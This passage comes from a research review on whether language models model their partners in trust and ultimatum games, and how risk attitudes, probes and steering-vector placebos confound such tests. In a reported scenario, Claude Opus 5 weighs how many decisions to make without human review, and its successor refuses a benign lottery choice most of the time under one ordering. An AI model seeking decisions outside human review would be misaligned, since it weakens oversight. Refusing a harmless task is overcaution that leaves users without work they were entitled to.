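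Two studies from late 2026 come closer by comparing a model's choice with the best response to a belief, meaning the choice that would earn the most if the belief were true. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) separates inferring a belief about an opponent from using one. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of the decisions checked, and in 96.3% when it was given the correct belief. It was therefore very good at using a correct belief but less good at forming one. Such a model might fail to adjust to a partner in a trust game because it predicts the partner's behaviour poorly, not because it ignores what the partner would do.

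*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested smaller models on card and board games with hidden information, including a simplified form of poker, and checked whether each action was a best response to the model's stated belief. Many matches happen by chance, since a random action in the simplified poker game is a best response half the time. A model that always makes the same move will also sometimes match its beliefs by coincidence. Where the action did depend on the situation, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for a Qwen model, 17 points above for a Mistral model, and 4 points below for an OLMo model. Some of the mismatch may come from the prompts. The belief prompt included an instruction to assume an opponent with no weaknesses to exploit, while the action prompt did not describe the opponent.

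Best responses are harder to define in a trust game than in poker, where only winning counts. An investor may be cautious or generous, so the transfer that would earn her the most money may not be the one that follows from her beliefs. A more informative test is to change her forecast of how much her partner will return and see whether her transfer moves in the same direction.

### Changing what the partner can do

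The other player can refuse an offer in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game. The possibility of refusal gives a proposer a reason to offer more if it thinks low offers are more likely to be refused, but not if it thinks every offer is equally likely to be refused.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave both games to ten models and collected 3,000 responses from each. They adapted the instructions from Andersen and colleagues' (2011) experiment in Indian villages, in which people offered 19% on average. Five models offered more when the other player could refuse.

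| Model | Released | Average share offered in the ultimatum game | More than in the dictator game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stakes |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 23% | No |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 34% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 2% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4% | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 2025 | 6% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 20% | Yes |
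| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 37% | No |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 45% | Yes |

Four of the six models from 2025 offered more in the ultimatum game, where the partner can retaliate, than in the game where it cannot, as did one of the four older models. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models fail to distinguish the two games. That may be too harsh, because a model that would give away more than a third of the money anyway, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, may already expect its offer to be accepted and have no reason to raise it.

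The prompts may also have affected the comparison. The ultimatum game instructions explain at length that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. A model that accepts this reasoning will not expect a low offer to be refused. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Kimi K1.5 made such low offers that they may have accepted it. The dictator prompt is shorter but directly tells the model to offer the minimum, which could lower its gifts and make its ultimatum offers look strategic by comparison.

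Even a clear difference between the games could come from memory. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about its offer mentioned that the responder might feel insulted, but also that proposers in many experiments offer 30–40% to avoid rejection. A model can repeat a well-known finding about the ultimatum game without working out what this particular responder would want.

The same study contains another test of incentives, because the sum to be divided ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Refusing a fifth of 20 rupees costs the responder 4 rupees, while refusing a fifth of 20,000 costs 4,000. In the Indian experiment, responders became less likely to refuse low offers as the stakes rose, and proposers offered a smaller share. A proposer who considers the responder's incentives should also offer a smaller share as the stakes rise, while one who considers only their own loss from a refusal might offer a larger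 one.

Most models offered somewhat less as the stakes rose, but the drop was usually smaller than in people and seldom steady. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered the share it offered at every step, and it was one of the models that gave more when the other player could *not* refuse. The two tests of incentives give conflicting results for the same model, so neither should be relied on alone.

The trust game differs from the dictator game in that the partner, called the trustee, can return money. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a large simulation with language models in which investors sent notably more when the trustee could do this, and attributes the difference to expectations of reciprocity. But the possibility of repayment also adds a chance of profit, so a risk-taking investor with no view of the trustee's aims would send more as well. Fining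 the trustee for keeping the money would be a better test, because it changes the trustee's incentives without changing its options.

### Judging a person's character

Researchers can also change what a model should expect by describing its partner's character. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) described people who were high or low in competence, benevolence (wanting to do good to others) and integrity (holding to sound principles). They then asked models to make decisions such as how much to lend a business owner or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. They ran 43,200 simulations with five models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and two Gemini models) and asked 1,000 people the same questions.

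The models responded more strongly to the descriptions than people did. For instance, their ratings of a senior manager differed by an average of 3.58 points between high and low competence, compared with 1.57 for people. In the babysitter scenario, GPT-5's decisions correlated at 0.83 with its competence ratings and 0.80 with its integrity ratings, compared with 0.48 and 0.43 for people. People also tended to see a competent person as kind and honest, while the models rated the three qualities more independently.

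Competence can matter even if the model ignores the other person's aims, because a good business owner is a better financial bet. Integrity and benevolence are closer to social modelling because they concern what someone will choose to do. In the loan scenario, GPT-5's decisions correlated at 0.61 with competence, 0.40 with integrity and only 0.13 with benevolence. That order is plausible for a lender, who needs a borrower to be able and willing to repay but not especially kind. However, a lender could also treat "honest" as a label for people who usually repay, without considering the borrower's intentions.

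The correlations may be too high, as Lerman and Dover acknowledge, because the models rated the person's character and made the decision in the same session. A model that has just rated someone as honest may lend more because that is consistent with its earlier text. The comparison between high and low descriptions is less vulnerable to this problem, since the researchers chose those descriptions.

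In the loan scenario, most models recommended about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman, although gender is not evidence about character. This shows that they responded to information about the borrower, but it is weak evidence that they were predicting what this borrower would do. Evidence for social modelling should show that a model's decisions change with relevant details but not with irrelevant ones.

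### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for expectations in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a label from those numbers. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activity contains information about the label.

In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) used 1,400 personal accounts of buying something that human readers had rated for trustworthiness. They probed three small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, at each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of the text. The best probes were right 66.5% of the time for Llama, 61.8% for Qwen and 66.9% for Mistral.

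These figures are modest, especially since they are the best of many attempts. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and the researchers tested each probe on about 280 accounts. If high and low ratings were equally common, the best of 1,024 useless probes could reach nearly 60% by chance. Llama's and Mistral's results are clearly better than that, but Qwen's is only slightly better. The signal is probably real, since it also appeared in other parts of the models, but it concerns whether a customer's story seems sincere. Yeo and colleagues did not test whether any model would risk anything by trusting the writer.

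Even a perfect probe would not show that a model uses the information. A language model picks up a great deal from a text, including much that has no effect on a particular answer. Suppose that x is an internal signal for how trustworthy the partner seems, y is a signal for how well past transfers have paid, and the model decides with this rule:

transfer = 0 × x + 2 × y

A model could represent how trustworthy its partner seems but base its transfer only on the partner's past payouts. A probe could then read that representation perfectly, and the reading might predict the transfer quite well, because partners who seem trustworthy usually have good records. But changing the representation would never change the transfer.

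Some recent studies have probed models while they were playing games, so that the internal signal is measured closer to a decision. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) had Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss 20B choose a move after up to 30 rounds of a simple game with random payoffs. The researchers looked for the opponent's strategy in each model's internal activity as it wrote its choice. The researchers attribute the models' difficulties to broken links between what the models observe, what they believe and what they do.

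*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) followed two signals as a model reasoned about its next move, one for the opponent's strategy and one for the move the model was about to make. In most games, the model was more likely to make the best move when the first signal identified the opponent's strategy correctly.

One opponent always cooperated, so defecting was the most profitable response. In early rounds, the model sometimes mistook this opponent for another type and leaned towards cooperating. By rounds 11 to 20 it had identified the opponent, and the signal for defecting grew as it reasoned. Another opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move, which makes cooperation the better choice in the long run. In almost half of those rounds, the model ended with the wrong belief about the opponent, but when its belief was right, it learned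 to cooperate. Recognising the opponent therefore made the model less cooperative in one case and more cooperative in the other, which a general tendency to cooperate or take risks would not explain.

This is better evidence that beliefs guide choices than a probe of isolated texts can give. It still isn't proof, because a clear history could make the opponent easier to identify and the best move more obvious without the identification affecting the move. To settle that, researchers would have to change the model's internal signal for the opponent directly, keep the history the same, and see whether the model's move changed.

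## Do language models have a general attitude to risk at all?

If a model's transfers come from general risk behaviour, its gambling choices should help to predict how much it sends. This prediction depends on the model taking risks in a similar way across tasks. If it is bold with one lottery and cautious with another, it has no general attitude to risk that could explain its trust. Researchers cannot assume this consistency by analogy with people, whose choices between lotteries often predict their trust poorly.

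The evidence on models is mixed. Many of the newest ones choose very consistently between simple gambles, mostly because they pick the option with the higher average payoff. But several become more cautious when the stakes, the beneficiary or the surrounding story changes.

### From a switching point to a number

Holt and Laury's list of lotteries changes the odds from row to row, but researchers can instead keep the odds fixed and raise the guaranteed amount offered as the alternative. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (otherwise nothing) and a guaranteed amount that rose from 5 to 15 tokens over eleven rows.

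The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. In the row that offers a sure 8, someone who cares only about the average will gamble. Suppose a subject takes the sure 8 but had gambled when the sure amount was 7. Her certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is worth as much to her as the gamble, lies between 7 and 8. If her utility from x tokens is x^a, where a is 1 for someone who cares only about the average and lower for someone more cautious, then at her certainty equivalent c:

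c^a = 0.5 × 20^a, so a = ln(0.5) / ln(c / 20)

Substituting 7 gives 0.66 and substituting 8 gives 0.76, so her a is between those values. Piet's square-root utility has an a of 0.5, and he would switch at 5 tokens if he considered only his winnings.

On this list, researchers record a risk-neutral subject as 9.5 if it takes the sure amount when the two options are tied at 10. A subject might score lower because it has little use for more than 8 tokens, rather than because it dislikes uncertainty. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations.

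### The same gamble in different words

OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards risk neutrality on this list, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They have also become steadier. The researchers reworded the question in 37 ways and added irrelevant details in 31 others, such as that a financial adviser would review the answer. With the most extreme fifth of these versions left out, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.01 tokens, while Claude Opus 5's moved by about 0.9. Claude Opus 5's also moved by 1.5 depending on whether it saw the eleven rows together or separately.

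Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the steadier models are doing arithmetic. Older models came closer to neutrality when they saw all the rows at once or wrote out their reasoning, which both make averages easier to compare. A calculation also gives the same result whatever the question's wording. A model that calculates has a definite attitude to risk, but only when the question leads it to calculate.

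Models that answer without reasoning first look more cautious. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models chose between investments by writing a single letter, and all twelve were risk-averse. A language model gives every possible next word or letter a score, and at a temperature of 1 the odds that it writes A rather than B are e^(score of A − score of B). In open-weight models, researchers can read these scores to see how strong a preference is, even when the choice never changes.

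The models ranked the investments consistently, but reordering the options or adding a third that was plainly worse could change the gap between the scores. Suppose option A scores higher and such a change lowers the gap by 0.5. If the gap was 2, the chance of choosing A falls from 88% to 82%, which few people would notice. If it was 0.2, the chance falls from 55% to 43%, and the preference reverses.

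The language of the question may also affect a model's answers. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two models with people in four cities. Both models were more risk-averse than the people. For Nanjing and Hong Kong, the models' answers were further from the human ones when the questions were in Chinese than when they were in English.

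### Higher stakes and other people's money

A model can give consistent answers about one gamble and still treat other gambles differently. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff of a gamble from $10 to $10 million while keeping its proportions the same. Claude Sonnet 5 valued the gamble at about 10% less than its average payoff at the lowest stakes and 24% less at the highest. The discount grew from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from nothing to 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the average payoff throughout.

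The researchers also varied who would receive the tokens. The certainty equivalents of six of the nine models are below.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

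The formula above gives Kimi K3 an a of 0.94 when it chooses for itself and 0.73 when it chooses for a person. This difference could distort a trust experiment. If a model plays the trust game as a human character but faces the lottery as itself, it may seem to take more risk in the lottery for reasons unrelated to the trustee.

Realistic stories had less effect on most models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse in only one of thirteen scenarios, which involved managing a pension fund, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one of those six, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10. It chose the 14 and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If that was its real reason, the choice reflects its preferences about independence rather than its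 attitude to risk.

In the same scenario, its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to choose 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the sure option first. A lottery control would lose most of its data if the order of its options had a similar effect.

### Do models at least keep their rank?

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for a general attitude to risk. Six models steered a simulated drone, prioritised hospital patients and chose investments. Each model rated the danger before deciding how boldly to act, so the researchers could compare models that perceived the same level of risk. Five of the six ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks.

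The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Leaving it out makes the ranking look more consistent across tasks. With all six models, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others is only 0.33, which could easily be chance. Even identical rankings wouldn't be enough to justify a lottery control, because every model could become much more cautious in one task without the ranking changing. The control compares a model with itself, so it also requires each model's level of caution to be the same across tasks.

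A model's attitude to lotteries may also not extend to other risks. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted many kinds of utility function to the lottery choices of six small models. The best function predicted 94% of one Llama model's choices, but only 60% for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Guessing would get about half right. All six models had scored as "average" on a standard questionnaire about financial risk, which therefore didn't detect these differences.

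The researchers then trained the models to follow chosen utility functions. With the better of two training methods, the models made the intended choice in about 85–98% of new lotteries. But on questions about everyday risks, the training changed their attitude to financial risks more than their attitudes to health, ethical, social and recreational ones. A model can therefore learn a precise attitude to lotteries without applying it equally to other risks.

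### Cautious bids in the St. Petersburg game

A cautious answer does not always come from caution. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. The average prize is

(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

which has no limit, yet people will pay only a small sum to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of zero, 25 named a finite amount, with a median of $20. At 0.7, 26 did, with a median of $10.

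The researchers changed the game to test whether the models had human-like reasons for these bids. One version ended after 20 tosses, which makes the average prize exactly $21. At a temperature of zero, 25 of the 28 models followed the calculation, mostly by bidding $21. At 0.7, 26 did, although half of the models had bid $10 or less for the original game. At least a dozen therefore seem to have more than doubled their bids for a game that never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, which no stable attitude to risk would produce.

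The team's standard for a human-like answer is debatable. It required the bid to fall when the game ended after 20 tosses, but this limit matters only after 20 tails in a row, a one-in-a-million event that a sensible person might ignore. Ignoring the limit would explain an unchanged bid, but not the higher bids that some models made. The researchers also did not put the same questions to people.

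Other versions gave similar results. With $10,000 and 100 chances to play, 15 models bid $100 each time, the most they could afford. When the prompt gave the player a job, only four models bid steadily more as the job's income rose, from farm-produce sorter to nurse to computer manager. Adding "Imagine you are a human" left about two-thirds of the response patterns unchanged.

The low bids in the original game may be a learned answer to a famous puzzle. That is a problem for lottery controls, because a model has more to calculate in a lottery with stated odds than in a trust game without them, and it might treat the two differently for that reason alone.

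### A signal that did not control the wagers

A model may have an internal state that governs its risk-taking, even if its answers are erratic. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for one using the realization effect, in which people tend to take more risk while a loss is still on paper, as with a fallen share they have not sold, and less once they have settled it. In prompts to 25 models, larger settled losses raised the next wager, the opposite of what happens in people.

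The researchers then examined Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. Using 756 pairs of prompts, they subtracted the model's average internal activity for paper outcomes from its average for settled ones. The resulting direction separated the two in 91% of new pairs, and in 81% of pairs that asked for a wager or an investment decision.

Next, the researchers used this signal as a steering vector, adding it to Gemma's internal activity to try to change its behaviour. If Gemma's wagers depended on the signal, pushing it in opposite directions should have moved them in opposite directions. The median change was zero at every strength, and the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, on a scale of 1 to 1,000, whichever way the researchers pushed.

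This is weak evidence that the difference between paper and settled losses doesn't affect Gemma's bets. In a related check, a similar vector only raised how often Gemma called an outcome settled from 14% to 20%, so the vector may just have been a poor way to test this. The researchers also tried only one model and one layer.

### Preferences and mistakes

Mistakes can look like preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated both at once for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. For a single choice among n options, their rule is

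P(option) = (1 − ε) × e^(βU) / (sum of e^(βU) over all options) + ε / n

where U is the option's value to the model, β is how closely its choices follow those values, and ε is the share of choices it makes at random. If ε is 0.2, even a model that otherwise always picks the better of two options will pick the worse one 10% of the time. On a list where the gamble is usually better, those slips would look like risk aversion. For longer games, the rule also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating moves.

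One study compared fifteen sets of one-off choices with three group games. The models valued other people's money about as much as their own in the one-off choices, but in the games they put almost all the weight on their own. This difference remained in the final round, where poor planning could not explain it. Estimates from one game predicted behaviour in the others fairly well.

This study measured generosity, fairness and environmental concern, not attitude to risk. But if one-off tests of generosity are a poor guide to how a model plays, one-off lotteries may be too.

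Leaving out risk can also distort the other estimates. In one of the games, players might lose part of their money unless they contributed enough between them, and contributing also helped the environment. A cautious model would contribute more, and Abels and colleagues' formula could count that caution as concern for the environment. All three models did appear more concerned for the environment in this game than in one about sharing a natural resource.

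### Trust and profit in one transfer

An experiment from February 2025 shows that an instruction about risk can change what looks like trust. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models play ten rounds as the investor, with $10 in each round. The trustee was a program that always returned none, half or all of the tripled transfer. They told some copies of each model to maximise profit and others to seek risk.

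They published each model's profit as a share of the maximum possible. Because the program returned a fixed share, it is possible to work backwards to the total that each model sent, out of $100:

| Model and instruction | Trustee returns nothing | Returns half | Returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | $7 | about $70 | about $62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, seek risk | $43 | about $97 | about $97 |
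| o3-mini, maximise profit | $0 | about $0 | about $10 |
| o3-mini, seek risk | $100 | $100 | $100 |

How much OpenAI's o3-mini transferred depended almost entirely on the instruction it received. Under one instruction, it gave everything, round after round, to a trustee that never returned any money. If transfers measured trust, o3-mini would have trusted this trustee completely under that instruction and not at all under the other.

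DeepSeek-R1 responded to the trustee as well as to the instruction. Its reasoning included the option of sending a small amount to test the trustee, then more if some came back. Li and colleagues see early signs of an ability to reason about other minds, but a profit-maximiser would run the same test on an unfamiliar slot machine. When told to maximise profit, DeepSeek-R1 also sent no more to the trustee that returned everything than to the one that returned half. Sending money is profitable with both, so the amount it sent depended on whether it would profit, not on how generous the trustee was.

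### What this does to a lottery control

If a model accepts the same odds from a trustee as from a lottery, it may be treating the trustee as just another gamble. It may also be reluctant to depend on a person, while some detail in the lottery's wording makes it equally wary of the lottery. Showing the rows together rather than separately shifted Claude Opus 5's answers by 1.5 tokens, and a shift that size could hide that reluctance even if it were sizeable.

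Finding no difference is even less informative for a model that calculates. If the prompt states the odds in both versions, the averages are the same, so the model gives the same answer. It might have detailed expectations about trustees, but it has no reason to use them when the odds are stated.

An experiment with a single lottery can also miss a real change in risk-taking. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most leading models switch from always gambling to always taking the sure amount within one row. If a treatment moves a model's switching point from 9.5 to 8.5 tokens, an experiment that offers only a sure 7 tokens won't detect the change, because the model gambles both before and after.

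Comparing the treatment with a placebo cancels out the effect of the lottery's wording only if that effect is equally strong in both groups. A treatment might change how the model responds to the wording, for instance by making it calculate more often. Researchers therefore need several lotteries that keep the trust game's payoffs and beneficiary but differ in wording and order. If a treatment raises transfers to a trustee by $3, and raises the amount staked in three such lotteries by $0, $1 and $3, the interaction effect is $3, $2 or $0, depending on which lottery the researcher chose.

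## What would count as a placebo for a language model?

The four-group design needs a sham treatment as well as a lottery. With a language model, the right sham depends on whether the treatment adds text to the prompt, shifts the model's internal activity with a steering vector, or trains the model further. Each of these can change behaviour in ways unrelated to the ingredient under test.

### Telling a model it has taken a drug

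In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) began each prompt with a sentence telling GPT-5-mini that it was on LSD, cocaine, alcohol or cannabis. A "sober" sentence served as the control. In each condition, the model answered 100 multiple-choice science questions and had to state the letter of its answer in a fixed format. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

| Opening sentence | Correct answers | No readable answer | Correct among readable answers |
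|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 45 | 21 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% |

Doudkin counted a missing letter as a wrong answer, and the drug sentences made missing letters much more common. If the alcohol sentence had only broken the format, about 23 of its 40 readable answers (57%) would have been correct. Broken formats account for about 22 of the 35 correct answers lost, and worse answers account for the other 13. For the other drugs, broken formats account for 65% to 81% of the loss. These estimates assume that the questions without a readable answer were no harder than the rest. Among readable answers, only the alcohol sentence lowered accuracy by clearly more than chance would.

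The same problem could arise in a trust game. If a researcher records an unreadable transfer as zero, a prompt that only makes the model ramble will seem to lower its trust. Researchers should therefore report unreadable answers separately for each condition.

Researchers can mislabel a nasal spray to separate a drug's effect from the effect of expecting it, but they can't do this with a prompt, which contains only words. A model told that it has inhaled oxytocin receives the treatment's name but no hormone. The closest human comparison is the saline spray that people believed to be oxytocin. The model has probably also read that oxytocin makes people trusting, and it may send more money only because it is reproducing what it read.

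An invented drug name would help a little as a placebo. If "oxytocin" raises transfers and a made-up hormone does not, the effect comes from what the model has learned about oxytocin rather than from the idea of having taken something, though it would still be an effect of expectation.

A prompt can have a proper placebo when the test is whether information changes the model's choices. Suppose the treatment is the sentence "Most people keep the promises they make." A neutral sentence of the same length and structure, such as "Most birds build the nests they use," would show whether any extra sentence changes the transfer. "Most clocks keep the time they show" would be a stricter placebo, because it also describes something reliable but doesn't mention people. If it raised transfers as much as the sentence about promises, the model would be responding to a reassuring tone rather than to information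 about people. Researchers would need several sentences of each kind, since small changes of wording can affect a model's choices. They should also match the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, because this can differ even when the word count is the same.

### Random vectors and positive controls

With a steering vector, the treated and untreated models read exactly the same prompt, so the name of the treatment cannot give it away. The researcher changes the model's internal activity h, at one layer or several, to

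h′ = h + α × v

where v is the vector and α is the strength of the push. A strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. The usual sham is therefore a random vector of the same length, which disturbs the activity equally but has no intended meaning.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, used random vectors as a control for a vector that makes models explain things by analogy. On a five-point scale combining the quality of the analogy with fluency and relevance, the analogy vector raised the score of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it at about 3.22. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, steered models towards occupations such as cashier or corporate lawyer. At a temperature of 1, Qwen2.5-7B clearly expressed the intended role in 9.3% of answers without steering and 32.0% with it. A random vector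 of the same size raised the figure by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Random vectors are an easy comparison to beat. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, represents each token at each layer with 4,096 numbers. The cosine between two vectors measures how far their directions agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). For two random vectors of that size, it typically differs from zero by only about

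1 / √4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

A random vector is therefore almost at right angles to any direction the model uses, whether for trust, risk or politeness. If it has no effect, this rules out the explanation that the trust vector works just by disturbing the model, but a vector for boldness might still raise transfers as much as the trust vector does.

A stricter placebo is a vector that has meaning. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that between 36% and 84% of each role vector's squared length lay along a direction that all six roles shared. When they injected the two parts separately, the shared part raised Qwen's success rate by 4.4 points and the role-specific part raised it by 16.9, so most of the effect came from the particular role rather than from playing a role in general.

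Researchers could do the same with trust and risk. If t is a vector for trust and r is a vector for taking risks in lotteries, then

t′ = t − ((t · r) / (r · r)) × r

removes the part of t that points along r. Xu used this method to remove the direction for the word "Imagine", which had made the model's output collapse at high strengths. If t′ still raised transfers and r did not, general risk-taking would be a less likely explanation. It would remain possible, because two vectors at right angles can still affect behaviour in similar ways.

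When steering has no effect, researchers need a positive control, a treatment that ought to work if the method works at all. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues could barely steer Llama 3.1 8B towards any role. They then built a vector for French in the same way, which made Qwen write clear French but failed on Llama at every strength. Their method's failure on Llama was therefore not limited to roles, and the weak role results are little evidence of how Llama represents roles. Other teams have steered the same Llama model successfully with different methods.

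Steering can also work on average but fail in many individual cases. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B. Steering made the intended answer less likely in about a third of all cases, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

The claim that a treatment raises trust but not risk-taking depends partly on a null result in the lottery. The treatment vector might leave wagers unchanged because no vector the researchers inject changes them. Walsh and Barkett's attempt to steer Gemma's wagers had this weakness. Researchers can address it by showing that a vector built for risk-taking, with the same method and of the same size, does change the lottery choices.

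### Steering generosity and measuring trust

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered a model in the trust game and called one of their checks a placebo test. They used Llama 3.1 8B and began with the dictator game, in which the model had $100 to divide. The model gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt called it a "generous decision maker", 22.1% when the prompt said "selfish" instead, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.

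The researchers then looked for the internal signals behind this difference. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many simpler signals called features. They compared the generous and selfish prompts in nine versions with different wording and sums of money, and kept only features that differed in the same direction in all nine. They then took the 2,048 of these with the largest differences, about one in 4,000 of all the features.

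A feature can differ between two prompts without affecting the gift. To check which features affected it, the researchers ran the generous prompt but set selected features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. They had sorted some of the features by whether they were more active during multi-step reasoning or during quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Replacing the values of the reasoning features lowered the gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the quick-judgement features and 0.6 for an equally large random set of unsorted features.

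That random set is a better placebo than a random direction because its features also differed between the generous and selfish prompts. But it matches the reasoning features only in number. If the activity of the random features differed less between the two prompts, replacing them was a smaller intervention.

Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 sorted features into a steering vector and applied it to prompts that mentioned neither generosity nor selfishness. As the investor in a trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when they added the vector, and 2.8% when they subtracted it.

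These are large effects on the usual measure of trust, but the vector came from a game in which nothing can be returned. The simplest explanation is that the vector made the model more or less generous. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model reuses some internal signals across games, which fits this explanation. They did not ask what the model expected the trustee to return, so the result does not show that the model's view of the trustee changed.

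The unsteered model also gave away far more in the dictator game (46.4%) than it sent in the trust game (16.4%), although only the trust game offered a chance of repayment. Subtracting the dictator-game gift from the trust-game transfer, as Cox did with people, would give this model a trust score of minus 30 percentage points. The wording may be responsible, since the dictator prompt asked how to "divide" the money, which suggests an equal split, while the trust prompt asked how much to "send".

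As a placebo test, Zhang and colleagues applied the same steering vector while the model answered three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The correct price for the ball is $1, though many people say $2. The second puzzle is about machines making widgets, and the third is about lily pads covering a lake. Steering barely changed the answers, and the researchers concluded that the vector does not simply alter numerical outputs.

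The puzzles are good evidence against a crude shift, such as a tendency to write larger numbers whatever the question, but weaker evidence against a subtler one. Many of the features that Zhang and colleagues labelled as self-interest promote words such as "zero" and "minimal", while those they labelled as fairness promote "half", "equal" and "50". A vector built from such features might shift any free choice between 0 and 100 towards the middle or towards zero. The puzzles are unlikely to reveal this because they have correct answers of 1, 5 and 7. A better test would be a free choice that affects nobody, such as how many of 100 seeds to plant in the left half of a field.

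The puzzles cannot rule out a change in risk-taking, because they involve no uncertainty. A vector that made the model reckless could raise its investment in the trust game without changing its answer that the ball costs $1.

Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to a risk task, which they presented as a check on whether its effects generalise, because attitudes to risk may be linked to generosity. The model divided $100 between a safe asset and a risky one that was equally likely to double the money or lose it. They plotted the distributions of its choices in an appendix but didn't state the direction or size of any change. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the extra 26.8 points in the trust game might come from risk-taking.

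Even a precise result would need careful interpretation, because this task isn't a lottery matched to the trust game. It has no second player, and the risky asset returns, on average, exactly what the model puts in, so a risk-neutral model could choose any amount. In the trust game, each dollar sent is tripled, and the odds of getting any of it back are unknown.

Injecting a vector for what the model expects of others would come closer to testing social modelling. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built separate vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it expects from others. The expectation vector changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the altruism vector did, so the two are at least partly distinct. The next step would be to inject each at equal strength in the trust game. If the expectation vector changed transfers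 even when the model's own generosity stayed the same, a general tendency to give could not explain the change.

Such a test should measure how much money the model sends, not how it explains the amount. When Sun and Zhang steered the model towards forgiveness, another model rated its answers as more forgiving. But the steered model sent less money in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it. It wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and proposed small transfers of around $30.

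### Steering reliance on a user's claims

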